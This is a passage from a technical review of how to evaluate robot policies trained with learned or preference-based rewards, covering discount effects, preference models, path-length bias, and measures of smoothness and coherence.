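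Energy measures also have to account for braking. When a knee bends under the robot's weight, its motor resists the motion, so the product of torque and speed is negative. If a researcher simply adds up these products, braking in one joint cancels driving in another. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), which studies a 33 kg robot, therefore also reports positive and negative work separately. If such a robot does 60 joules of positive work and 50 of negative work per metre, its cost of transport is 0.031 when the two are added together and 0.185 when only positive work counts. Unless the motors recover energy from braking, the higher figure is closer to what the battery has to supply.

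People judging clips can't see how much energy an agent uses, so training on their choices does little to reward saving energy, except where economical movement also looks better. If one of two preference-trained walkers has a lower cost of transport, the cause may well be the training algorithm or luck, rather than a reward function that better captures what the judges wanted.

### How a reward makes an agent fast or slow

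Suppose a learned reward gives the arm 1 for every step at which the drawer is open and 0 for every other step, and the rollout continues after success. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that opens the drawer at step $t$ earns

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} 0.99^k = \frac{0.99^t}{0.01}$$

This is about 60 for step 50 and 22 for step 150. Ending the rollout at step 500 would lower both by less than 1.

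How much a robot gains by hurrying depends on the discount factor, which the experimenter chooses. Christiano and colleagues used 0.995 for their simulated robots, which makes opening the drawer at step 50 worth 156 and opening it at step 150 worth 94. Suppose the arm can either snatch at the handle, which opens the drawer at step 50 but works only half the time, or approach it carefully and always succeed at step 150. At 0.99, snatching is better, with an average of 30 against 22. At 0.995, the careful approach is better, with 94 against 78. Two laboratories that used different discount factors could therefore train on the same learned reward and get a hasty robot and a careful one.

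How strongly a reward function discourages delay depends on the difference between its rewards for a finished task and a nearly finished one. Suppose it gives 0.9 for each step at which the hand rests on the handle of the closed drawer, and 1 for each step after the task is finished. An arm that reaches the handle at step 50 but waits until step 150 to finish loses only 0.1 per step, or 3.8 in total after discounting. If resting on the handle earned nothing, the same delay would lose 38. An imperfect training algorithm may never correct the smaller loss, so the result could be a slow arm that still succeeds every time.

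The arm behaves much worse if opening the drawer ends the rollout. It then receives the reward of 1 only once, while waiting with its hand on the handle earns a total of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. A better training algorithm therefore more reliably produces an arm that reaches the handle and never pulls it.

### Why preferences leave the incentive to finish open

Anyone would prefer a clip in which the drawer opens to one in which the hand just rests on the handle, and the reward in this example fits that choice, since 1 is more than 0.9. The trouble is that choices between clips of equal length carry information only about differences in reward. Let $r' = r + c$ be a second reward function that adds the same constant to every step. For two segments of $k$ steps each, the Bradley-Terry model gives

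$$P'(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[\left(\sum_t r^2_t + kc\right) - \left(\sum_t r^1_t + kc\right)\right]} = P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$$

where $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the rewards in the first and second segment. The term $kc$ cancels, so both reward functions give every possible choice the same probability, and collecting more choices doesn't help.

The constant $c$ does change the incentive to finish. Finishing is now worth $1 + c$ and waiting forever is worth $90 + 100c$, so finishing is better only if $c$ is below about −0.9. At $c = -1$, finishing is worth 0 and waiting forever is worth −10. The same preferences are therefore compatible with both opening the drawer at once and never opening it.

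*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument in general form. It also points out that the constant is harmless when all rollouts have the same length, which may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, so often fix the length. The documentation for `imitation`, a software library for reward learning, includes a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful".

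A constant that is too low causes the opposite problem. Suppose an emergency stop also ends the rollout and gives a reward of −5, while opening the drawer would take another 50 steps at −1 each, or about −39 after discounting. Unless success brings a large bonus, the arm does best by triggering the emergency stop. Both failures also occur when rewards are learned from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows how rewards that are never negative can lead an agent to go round in circles rather than complete its task, and *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that heavy penalties can make it end the episode without finishing.

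One remedy is to treat the rollout as continuing after it ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) does this for demonstrations by learning a separate reward for the state after the end. With preferences, a researcher can pad any clip that ends early with extra steps that always earn 0. If a clip ends after one step and is padded to three, it contains the constant once, while a three-step clip that doesn't end early contains it three times, so the constant no longer cancels. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that padding reduced the problem in small grid worlds but often left some arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task.

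### Judging a clip by where it leads

The calculation so far has assumed that people add up the reward within a clip, but Knox and colleagues doubt this. For example, a vehicle on a grid might lose 1 point per move until it reaches its goal, five moves away. In one clip it makes two moves towards the goal, and in another it makes two moves away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often, although almost everyone would pick the first.

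In their alternative, people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible course. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest return an agent can get from state $s$. If actions have certain outcomes, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

The best return from the starting point is −5. The first clip ends three moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. When negative regret replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, the first clip has a 98% chance of being preferred.

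Regret also changes with the constant. If each move earned +1 instead of −1, it would be best to avoid the goal forever. An agent could still do that from the end of either clip, so both clips would have zero regret and the model would predict an even split. If people consistently pick the first clip, their choices are therefore evidence against the +1, which they could not be under the usual model.

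Knox and colleagues compared two models of human preference, one based on summed reward and the other on regret, using 1,812 choices from 50 people who watched clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, where lower is better. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

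With roughly 20 to 90 choices, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the other model. With about 180 or more, rewards from both models always did. The participants had practised the task and knew what everything was worth in dollars, whereas someone watching a robot arm has to work out what counts as good.

A practical drawback of regret is that the program has to re-estimate the best possible return whenever the learned reward changes. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) also object that a judge may not know the best course. In their model, the judge adds the reward in the clip to an estimate of how well the agent would do afterwards if it carried on as it does now. This also favours the clip that heads towards the goal. But their method trains the policy directly from preferences, so it produces no learned reward to evaluate.

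People's choices seem to depend partly on their instructions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to judge by summed reward or by regret, and their choices moved close to whichever model they had learned. Rewording the question alone had a less consistent effect. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which discourages thinking about where a clip leads. Their instructions for the cheetah were to prefer moving right "as fast as possible", so the cheetah's speed partly reflects the instructions.

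Scripted teachers add up the ground-truth reward, so they favour a clip that heads towards the goal only if that reward gives credit for progress. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole rollouts because summed-reward labels for short segments don't match human judgements. If two rollouts start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, summed reward and regret rank them identically. However, a choice between long rollouts contains less information about which moments were good.

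If people judge by regret but the program assumes they add up rewards, the network learns how far each action falls short of the best one, rather than a reward. This value is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. Knox and colleagues (2023) proved that training on a perfect estimate of it still leads to the best behaviour, whatever the discount factor. Learning is also faster, because the agent is penalised immediately for every wasted step. With an imperfect estimate, a loop such as letting go of the handle and grasping it again can have a positive total, and the agent may repeat it forever. An efficient agent may therefore have trained on a function that indicates which action to take next in this particular environment, rather than what people want.

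### A human reward for a navigating robot

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured path length in an experiment with real human choices. The judges compared pairs of clips in which a simulated off-road robot drove to a goal among obstacles. They made 350 comparisons and also gave reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers fitted a reward to this data, froze it and added it to the environment's own reward:

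$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \lambda \, \hat r_{\text{human}}$$

Nayak and colleagues ran 30 rollouts per method in an environment whose reward already encouraged progress towards the goal and penalised driving close to obstacles. The policy trained on this reward alone had an average path length of 11.02 (standard deviation 0.96) and succeeded 67.5% of the time. The policy trained with the human reward as well, at a weight of $\lambda = 0.2$, had an average path length of 10.92 (standard deviation 0.19) and succeeded 77.5% of the time.

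The difference in path length is less than 1% and well within the spread, so it is hardly evidence of greater efficiency. The gain in success amounts to three rollouts in 30, and detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 310 rollouts per policy. The smaller spread in path length looks more interesting, but it didn't recur when the researchers compared four ways of fitting the human reward at the same weight. There the standard deviations ranged from 0.52 to 1.33. The averages were:

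| Data and penalties used in fitting | Obstacle clearance | Path length | Success rate | Preferred by blinded judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 1.78 | 11.72 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 2.01 | 11.65 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with a penalty for large or unsteady rewards | 2.05 | 12.04 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 2.18 | 11.20 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

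The version with the longest paths had the highest success rate and did best with the three judges, who compared rollouts without knowing which policy had produced them. The version fitted to choices alone stayed closest to obstacles and did worst with the judges. The differences in path length are again within the spread, but the judges clearly weren't choosing mainly by path length.

Nayak and colleagues also describe a score called "combined reward", the total return under the evaluation reward. If one of the policies was trained on that reward, the comparison is circular. Had the human reward encouraged the robot to drive in circles, a policy trained on it would have done so and earned the higher score. A high score shows that the training algorithm worked, but a low score would be more useful because it would reveal that training had failed to maximise the reward, making the robot's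 behaviour poor evidence about the reward's quality. Clearance, path length and success avoid this circularity, since the simulator measures them without the learned reward. For clearance, though, the paper's comparison with the environment-only policy relies on example paths instead of averages.

### Failed rollouts and useful detours

Those example paths come only from successful rollouts. This is reasonable for an illustration, since a crashed robot has no complete path to show, but averaging only over successes can mislead. Suppose two arms each attempt the drawer from 25 easy starting positions and 25 hard ones. The first takes 60 steps from every easy position and fails from every hard one. The second always succeeds, taking 50 steps from each easy position and 150 from each hard one. The first arm averages 60 steps over its successes and the second averages 100, even though the second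 is faster from every position where both succeed.

Counting each failure as the full 500 steps reverses the order, giving 280 steps for the first arm and 100 for the second, but the size of the gap depends on the time limit. SPL scores failures as zero, which mixes efficiency with success again. On the 25 starting positions from which both arms succeed, the first arm takes 60 steps and the second takes 50. This comparison leaves out the hard positions, so the success rates should be reported with it.

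Even a fair comparison helps only if people want the shorter path. A robot carrying a full cup should move slowly, and one that wipes a table has to cover the whole surface. A robot that passes people in a corridor can save time by brushing past them, which is why Nayak and colleagues wanted a human reward. A reward that captured people's wishes perfectly could therefore lower a robot's SPL. The judges in their study gave both shorter paths and safer clearance as reasons for their choices, but near an obstacle the robot has to take a longer path to get more clearance. Path length alone can't show whether the learned reward balances the two as the judges wanted.

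## Smoothness of motion

Two robot arms can open a drawer in the same time and along the same path even if one of them shakes. Measures of time and distance miss this difference, which matters on real hardware. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone whose neural-network controller sent such shaky commands that its motors could overheat. Training for smoother commands cut the drone's power consumption by almost 80%. Smoothness has several definitions, which can rank the same two agents differently, and it often depends on choices unrelated to the reward.

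### Jerk

Velocity is the rate at which position changes, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Four consecutive positions are enough to estimate it. For their RoboEval benchmark, Wang and colleagues average the size of this estimate over a rollout:

$$J = \frac{1}{T-3} \sum_{t=1}^{T-3} \left\lVert \frac{p_{t+3} - 3p_{t+2} + 3p_{t+1} - p_t}{(\Delta t)^3} \right\rVert$$

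Here $p_t$ is the position of the hand, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $T$ is the number of recorded positions. Using joint angles instead of hand positions in the same formula gives joint jerk.

Suppose a program records the positions of two hands every 0.1 seconds. The steady hand is at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, and the uneven hand is at 0, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 4 cm. Both cover 4 cm in 0.4 seconds. For the steady hand, the numerator is 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0, so its jerk is zero. For the uneven hand, it is 3.5 − 6 + 4.5 − 0 = 2 cm for the first four positions and −2 cm for the last four. Dividing 0.02 m by 0.001 s³ gives a mean absolute jerk of 20 m/s³, although the recorded positions of the two hands are never more than half a centimetre apart.

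The formula magnifies measurement errors in the same way. If each position has an independent random error of 0.1 mm, the weights 1, 3, 3 and 1 produce an error of √20 × 0.1 mm, or about 0.45 mm, in the numerator. With steps of 0.05 seconds, this adds about 3.6 m/s³ of jerk along each axis, even if the hand is standing still. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it adds about 450 m/s³. Simulators report exact positions, so this is mainly a problem on real robots. Researchers can filter the recordings first, but they have to filter every policy's recording the same way, because the same movement gets different scores under different filters, as Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015) warn in *On the analysis of movement smoothness*.

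Mean jerk also depends heavily on speed. Playing the same movement at half speed divides its jerk by eight, so a policy can look smooth just by moving slowly.

### Changes in the commands

Jerk describes how the robot moved. Another family of measures describes what the policy told it to do. The simplest is the average change in the action from one step to the next:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert$$

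*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) reports the first, second and third differences of the actions, while *EMMA* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only second differences of joint angles. Second differences can distinguish steady motion from alternating motion when first differences are the same size. For example, commands of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 change by 0.1 per step, and so do commands of 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0. The second differences are zero for the steady rise and 0.2 in magnitude for the alternation.

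The result also depends on whether each action is a displacement or a target position. If a hand moves steadily by 1 cm per step, the displacement commands are 1, 1, 1 and never change, while the target positions are 1, 2, 3 and change by 1 cm every step. Mai and colleagues evaluated policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO, which uses displacements, and RoboTwin2.0, which uses target joint positions. They warn against averaging the scores of the two.

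None of these measures shows how the robot moves in response to its commands. Its motion may be smoother than the commands if a heavy arm absorbs the shaking, or rougher if a loose joint wobbles.

Mysore and colleagues proposed a score that gives more weight to faster shaking. A Fourier transform splits the command signal into oscillations of different frequencies, and the score adds up their sizes, each multiplied by its frequency:

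$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

Here, $M_i$ is the size of the oscillation at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies, and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. A lower score means smoother motion. One full oscillation takes at least two commands, so the score covers only frequencies up to $f_s/2$. Mysore and colleagues caution that scores from different tasks may not be comparable.

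### Measures from the study of human movement

Researchers who study recovery from stroke use a different idea of smoothness. Balasubramanian and colleagues define a smooth movement as one that doesn't keep slowing down and speeding up again, whatever its size and duration. A measure of this has to be free of units. Hogan and Sternad (2009), in *Sensitivity of Smoothness Measures to Movement Duration, Amplitude, and Arrests*, showed that jerk measures with units vary counterintuitively with smoothness, while a dimensionless one behaves properly. Its logarithmic form, log dimensionless jerk, is

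$$\text{LDLJ} = -\ln\left[ \frac{(t_2 - t_1)^3}{v_{\text{peak}}^2} \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \left( \frac{d^2 v}{dt^2} \right)^2 dt \right]$$

where $v$ is the speed, $v_{\text{peak}}$ its highest value, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the start and end of the movement. Balasubramanian and colleagues print the exponent as 5, but the units cancel only if it is 3.

Scores closer to zero indicate smoother motion. A straight reach with the lowest possible total squared jerk scores −5.3. If the hand stops halfway and starts again, making two such reaches in the same total time, the score is −8.1. Neither score changes with speed, but mean jerk does. The interrupted reach has four times the mean jerk of the smooth one when both take the same time, but only half as much when it takes twice as long. Mean jerk can therefore rank a slow, hesitant reach as smoother than a quick, fluid one.

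Spectral arc length starts from the speed of the hand and splits it into frequencies. A single smooth reach has one rise and fall in speed, and its spectrum, the curve of size against frequency, drops away simply. Stopping and restarting adds humps to the curve and makes it longer. biorehab's *Movement Smoothness*, a web page from the laboratory that developed the measure, traces it to a 2012 paper. The 2015 version, SPARC, is

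$$\text{SPARC} = -\int_0^{\omega_c} \sqrt{ \left( \frac{1}{\omega_c} \right)^2 + \left( \frac{d\hat V}{d\omega} \right)^2 } \; d\omega$$

Here $\hat V(\omega)$ is the size of the spectrum at frequency $\omega$ divided by its size at zero. The calculation stops at $\omega_c$, the frequency above which the spectrum stays below a chosen threshold, or at a fixed maximum if that is lower. Healthy people score around −1.6 on SPARC and −6 on log dimensionless jerk when they reach for a target.

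Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend SPARC because it tolerates noise better than log dimensionless jerk, which can be badly distorted even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. SPARC remains reliable at a ratio of 10. When noise is constant, both measures underestimate the smoothness of slow movements, but SPARC's error is smaller. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes later studies of stroke patients that also support using SPARC.

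SPARC ignores frequencies above a set limit, which matters more for robots than for people. *CKATool*, a toolbox for analysing arm movements in rehabilitation, describes 20 Hz as the typical upper limit because it covers the frequencies relevant to human movement. A robot that receives 100 commands per second can shake at 40 Hz, and SPARC with that limit would ignore the shaking. SPARC also uses only speed, so it would ignore a sharp turn at constant speed.

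Both measures depend on the task. A hand has to slow down to grasp a drawer handle, so even the best opening has a dip in speed. Scoring the reach and the pull separately avoids counting this dip as a flaw. Repetition can also lower a smoothness score. Balasubramanian and colleagues simulated a hand moving back and forth between two targets and found that 20 round trips scored as less smooth than 10, although the individual movements were the same. They recommend dividing a rhythmic movement into its parts, scoring each part and averaging the scores. For a simulated walker, each part would be a stride. If the whole walk is scored at once, an agent may look less smooth only because it takes more strides.

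### Policies that look smoother than they are

An arm that never moves has zero jerk and constant commands, so it scores as perfectly smooth on both kinds of measure. Log dimensionless jerk is an exception because it is undefined when the peak speed is zero.

Mai and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on the two-armed tasks in RoboTwin2.0. Pi-0.5, one of the policies in RoboEval, succeeded in 44% of rollouts. LingBot-VA, which predicts how the scene will develop before it chooses its actions, succeeded in 82%. Yet Pi-0.5 appeared smoother. To explain this, the researchers counted "low-motion failures", failed rollouts in which the average change in the action stays below a threshold. These made up 95.3% of Pi-0.5's failures, and they concluded that stalling had made the policy look smooth.

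Their figures for the third difference of the commands support only part of this explanation:

| Policy | Successful rollouts | Failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Pi-0.5 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| FastWAM | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| LingBot-VA | 0.031 | 0.060 |

Pi-0.5 was smoother than LingBot-VA even when both succeeded. Weighting the rows by success rate gives an overall gap of about 0.014, and about half of it remains when only successes are counted. Most of the rest comes from LingBot-VA's failures, which were unusually jerky.

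"Low motion" also seems to be relative here. Almost exactly a quarter of each policy's successful rollouts fall below the threshold too, which suggests the researchers set it separately for each policy. Pi-0.5 changed its command by 0.034 per step in failed rollouts and 0.058 in successful ones, so on average it slowed down rather than froze. The problem is real, but counting low-motion failures doesn't measure how much it distorts a smoothness score. As with path length, it is safer to compare policies only on starting positions from which both succeed.

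Mai and colleagues also conclude that motion measures are most informative when success rates are high or close together, as when two reward-learning methods tie. On LIBERO, the policies Pi-0.5 and X-VLA had similar success rates (96.6% and 95.8%), but the second difference of X-VLA's commands was about twice as large (0.245 against 0.124).

Wang and colleagues also compared their policies with the human demonstrators, and the policies had lower hand jerk in 26 of the 48 comparisons. When the task was lifting a pot, all six policies had lower jerk than the demonstrators. X-VLA never lifted the pot, yet its jerk was 36 m/s³, compared with 63 m/s³ for the demonstrators. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to the way learned policies generate actions, not to better control. The demonstrators made many small corrections, which raise jerk.

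Speed probably contributes as well, because the demonstrators were several times faster. On valve turning, the policies' best task, Pi-0.5 succeeded 72% of the time. Its jerk was 3.0 m/s³, compared with 3.6 for people, but it took an average of 528 steps, compared with 150 for people. If all its failures ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, its successes took about 344. Slowing the human movement to that pace would reduce its jerk to about 0.3 m/s³, a tenth of the policy's. Some of that difference arises because the policy's hand travelled three times as far. Even so, the lower raw figure does not show that Pi-0.5 moved more smoothly than a person would at the same speed.

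### Smoothness that doesn't come from the reward

Many robot policies use action chunking: they predict a series of actions and carry out several before predicting again. Actions within a chunk tend to fit together, but the command may jump between chunks. Mai and colleagues measure these jumps separately. On LIBERO, X-VLA had smaller jumps than Pi-0.5 (0.161 against 0.298), though it was less smooth overall. On RoboTwin2.0, Pi-0.5 carried out all 32 actions of a chunk, while FastWAM switched to a new chunk after 24, which the researchers say makes its commands more prone to jumps. Chunking alone doesn't guarantee smoothness. ACT and Diffusion Policy both used chunks of 16 actions in RoboEval, but when packing a box, ACT's jerk was 6.8 m/s³ and Diffusion Policy's was 30 m/s³.

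A filter between the policy and the motors can also remove fast changes, though Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently when used with neural-network controllers.

The control rate, the number of commands per second, strongly affects jerk. Suppose a hand alternates at every step between 0.5 mm to one side of its path and 0.5 mm to the other. The jerk is 4 m/s³ at 10 commands per second and 500 m/s³ at 50. A policy with a low control rate cannot shake quickly, even if nothing in its training discourages shaking.

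Randomness in the policy's choice of action also makes its commands less smooth. If every command contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the change between consecutive commands has a standard deviation of 0.14, even when the average command is constant. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the policy's average command instead of a random draw. It would be unfair to compare an agent that has this randomness with one that doesn't.

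An agent's motion can be shaky without any flaw in the reward function, because the training algorithm also affects smoothness. Mysore and colleagues trained 11 agents with each of several algorithms to swing up a pendulum. Agents trained with SAC averaged a return of −140 and those trained with DDPG −146, but DDPG's score for shaky commands was five times as high. The researchers also built a task with no noise or complicated physics, in which the agent only has to close the gap between its position and a moving goal. The best action is to move by exactly the size of the gap, but the agents learned to make large moves back and forth, overshooting the goal each time.

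Researchers can train it away without changing the reward. Ahn and colleagues add a penalty to the policy's training objective for differences between the actions it would take in consecutive states:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \frac{k}{K} \, \lambda \; \mathbb{E} \lVert \mu(s_t) - \mu(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual objective, $\mu(s)$ the policy's average action in state $s$, and $\lambda$ the final strength of the penalty. The fraction $k/K$ is the share of training completed, so the agent first learns the task and then learns to do it smoothly. These are averages over ten training runs with SAC on locomotion tasks, using a version of the frequency score:

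| Task | Return without penalty | Return with penalty | Shakiness without penalty | Shakiness with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,656 | 4,251 | 2.29 | 0.56 |
| Hopper | 2,656 | 3,046 | 1.51 | 0.26 |
| Walker2d | 4,189 | 4,714 | 1.27 | 0.42 |

The margins of error for the returns overlap, but the differences in smoothness are much larger than the margins of error for smoothness. On Ant, applying the full penalty from the start made the agent even smoother (0.29) but lowered its return to 2,572. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) also adds penalties to the policy's objective, including one on second differences.

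The clearest example of methods that succeed equally often but differ in smoothness is a simulated arm that places a cube on a table. The ordinary agent succeeded 99.3% of the time and the agent with Ahn's penalty 99.1%, but the ordinary agent's commands were almost eight times as shaky, even though both had trained on the same reward function. A difference this large between two preference-trained agents could therefore come from how they were trained on their rewards as easily as from the rewards themselves.

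Sensor noise can shrink the advantage of training with a smoothness penalty. When Ahn and colleagues added strong noise to the Hopper's observations, the smoothness score (lower is smoother) rose from 0.26 to 1.43 for the agent trained with the penalty and from 1.51 to 2.50 for the ordinary agent. A score from a noise-free simulation can therefore be a poor predictor of how smoothly the same policy will move a real robot.

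Researchers also often subtract a penalty for changes in action from the reward, but this doesn't always work. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that such a penalty can increase shaking when rewards are rare. So shaky motion doesn't prove that the reward leaves out smoothness.

### When a learned reward cannot express smoothness

As Mysore and colleagues point out, a reward can encourage smoothness only if its inputs contain enough information to calculate smoothness. Many learned rewards take only the current state and action as input. Suppose one joint receives pushes of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and another receives +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A reward that depends only on the current action gives both sequences the same total, because they contain the same actions in a different order. The penalty for large torques in the original Gym tasks depends only on the current action, so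 it discourages forceful pushes but not rapid alternation between them.

A reward network can judge smoothness more easily if the state includes some history. Meta-World's state contains the hand's current and previous positions, and the action indicates roughly where the hand will go next. These three positions are enough to estimate acceleration, so a reward network with these inputs could learn to penalise sudden changes in speed. To penalise jerk directly, it would need at least one more past position, because estimating jerk takes four.

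A judge can assess smoothness only if its input shows any shaking. The vision-language model that Katkuri and colleagues used as a judge ranked still images, and such rankings contain no direct information about smoothness. Video can also fail to show shaking if the frame rate is too low. At 10 frames per second, a clip cannot properly show shaking faster than 5 Hz, and a hand that shakes exactly 10 times per second appears motionless because every frame captures it at the same point.

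Image resolution also limits how much shaking a judge can see. If a clip shows a scene one metre wide in 200 pixels, each pixel covers 5 mm. A hand that shakes 1 mm to either side of its path then moves by less than half a pixel. If it switches sides at every 0.05-second step, its jerk is 64 m/s³, more than twice that of Pi-0.5 when packing the box. A judge would probably not notice, so the judge's choices would not train the reward to penalise the shaking.

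Even visible shaking may not affect people's choices. Christiano's instructions for the Hopper put movement to the right first, so anyone who followed them would have chosen a shaky Hopper over a smooth one that moved less far to the right.

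## Coherence of behaviour over time

Coherence has no standard definition in robotics. A workable definition is steady progress towards one goal, without stalling, undoing earlier progress or making unrelated movements. This differs from smoothness, which concerns changes from one instant to the next. A hand that drifts back and forth in front of a drawer, 5 cm to either side every four seconds, makes no progress towards opening it. Yet its jerk is at most 0.2 m/s³, far below the 6.8 m/s³ of ACT, the smoothest policy on RoboEval's box-packing task. Another arm may shake all the way to the handle and still open the drawer without turning back.

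Coherence also differs from efficiency, which concerns the total time or effort a task takes. A robot arm that loses its grip twice but opens the drawer by step 60 is more efficient, though less coherent, than one that takes 200 steps and never loses progress.

### Progress curves

To measure coherence, a researcher needs a number for how much of the task is complete at each moment, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Over a rollout, these numbers form a progress curve. For the drawer, the researcher might give up to 0.5 for bringing the hand to the handle and up to another 0.5 for pulling the drawer open. Write $\Phi_t$ for the progress at step $t$ and $M_t$ for the highest progress so far. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, summarise the curve with three main measures:

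$$\text{path-weighted progress} = \Phi_T \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; \Phi_T - \Phi_0)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}|}$$

$$\text{cumulative regret area} = \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{t=0}^{T} (M_t - \Phi_t)$$

$$\text{stagnation ratio} = \text{share of steps with } |\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}| < \varepsilon$$

Suppose two arms each open a drawer and pass the success test. The first moves steadily through the task, with progress of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Its ups and downs add up to 1, so its path-weighted progress is 1 × 1/1 = 1, and its regret area is 0. The second reaches the handle, backs away, returns and backs away again before opening the drawer, with progress of 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Its ups and downs add up to 2, so its path-weighted progress is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. At two of the seven moments its progress is 0.25 below its best so far, which gives a regret area of 0.5/7, or about 0.07.

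Multiplying the fraction by the final progress keeps an arm from scoring well by stopping early. If an arm gets a tenth of the way and stops, the fraction is 1, but the path-weighted progress is 0.1. The regret area depends on how long a loss lasts. An arm that opens the drawer, knocks it shut and leaves it (progress 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) has a regret area of 0.6, while one that soon reopens it (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) has 0.2, although both lost the same amount of progress.

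The stagnation ratio is harder to interpret. It can't distinguish an arm that hesitates from one that waves about elsewhere, because neither changes the progress. It also depends on the frame rate. Ji and colleagues recommend setting the threshold $\varepsilon$ from the noise in the progress readings. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.036. An arm that advances evenly over 20 frames gains 0.05 per frame and has a stagnation ratio of 0. If the same motion is recorded over 100 frames, the arm gains 0.01 per frame and the ratio is 1, although the arm never paused. Ji and colleagues rejected a similar measure, the share of steps with a clear gain, for this reason. On a curve that never falls, the stagnation ratio is one minus that share.

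Noise also lowers path-weighted progress, because every false rise and fall makes the curve longer. With the same error of 0.01, the 20-frame run still scores about 1, but the 100-frame run drops to about 0.7. A slow agent can therefore look less coherent than a fast one when both advance steadily. Smoothing the curves and sampling the same number of frames from every rollout would reduce the problem.

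*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the final and net progress in the first formula with the highest progress reached, and divided the regret area by that highest progress. If an arm opens the drawer and then pushes it shut (progress 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), its path-weighted progress is 0 under the old formula and 0.5 under the new one. Choosing between the two versions resembles choosing between last-step and any-step success. Because the formulas differ, scores from the two versions cannot be compared.

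### Successful runs that differ

Ji and colleagues applied these measures to five policies in RoboTwin2.0, with 50 rollouts per policy on each of seven long two-armed tasks. The policies were ACT, Diffusion Policy and three large pretrained ones, Pi-0, RDT and OpenVLA-OFT. The progress curves came from a process reward model, a network that estimates from images how far a task has advanced. They used the model from *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which was developed for training robots.

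In the Handover Mic task, one arm passes a microphone to the other. Among successful rollouts, Diffusion Policy averaged a path-weighted progress of 0.95, ahead of Pi-0 at 0.88 and RDT at about 0.85. Diffusion Policy's regret area was 0.003, compared with 0.010 for Pi-0 and 0.026 for OpenVLA-OFT.

However, Diffusion Policy completed only 44% of its rollouts, while Pi-0 completed 98% and RDT 100%. Ji and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy succeeds when everything goes to plan but recovers poorly when something goes wrong. Counting only its successes hides these poor recoveries. Its regret area over all 50 rollouts was 0.055, which implies an average of roughly 0.1 in the failures. Comparing Pi-0 with RDT is fairer because nearly all their rollouts count, and they differ by only about 0.04 in path-weighted progress.

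Handover Block, a similar task with a block, comes closer to a real tie in success. These figures cover all rollouts, including failures:

| Policy | Rollouts completed | Path-weighted progress | Regret area | Stagnation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 44% | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ACT | 42% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Pi-0 | 40% | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
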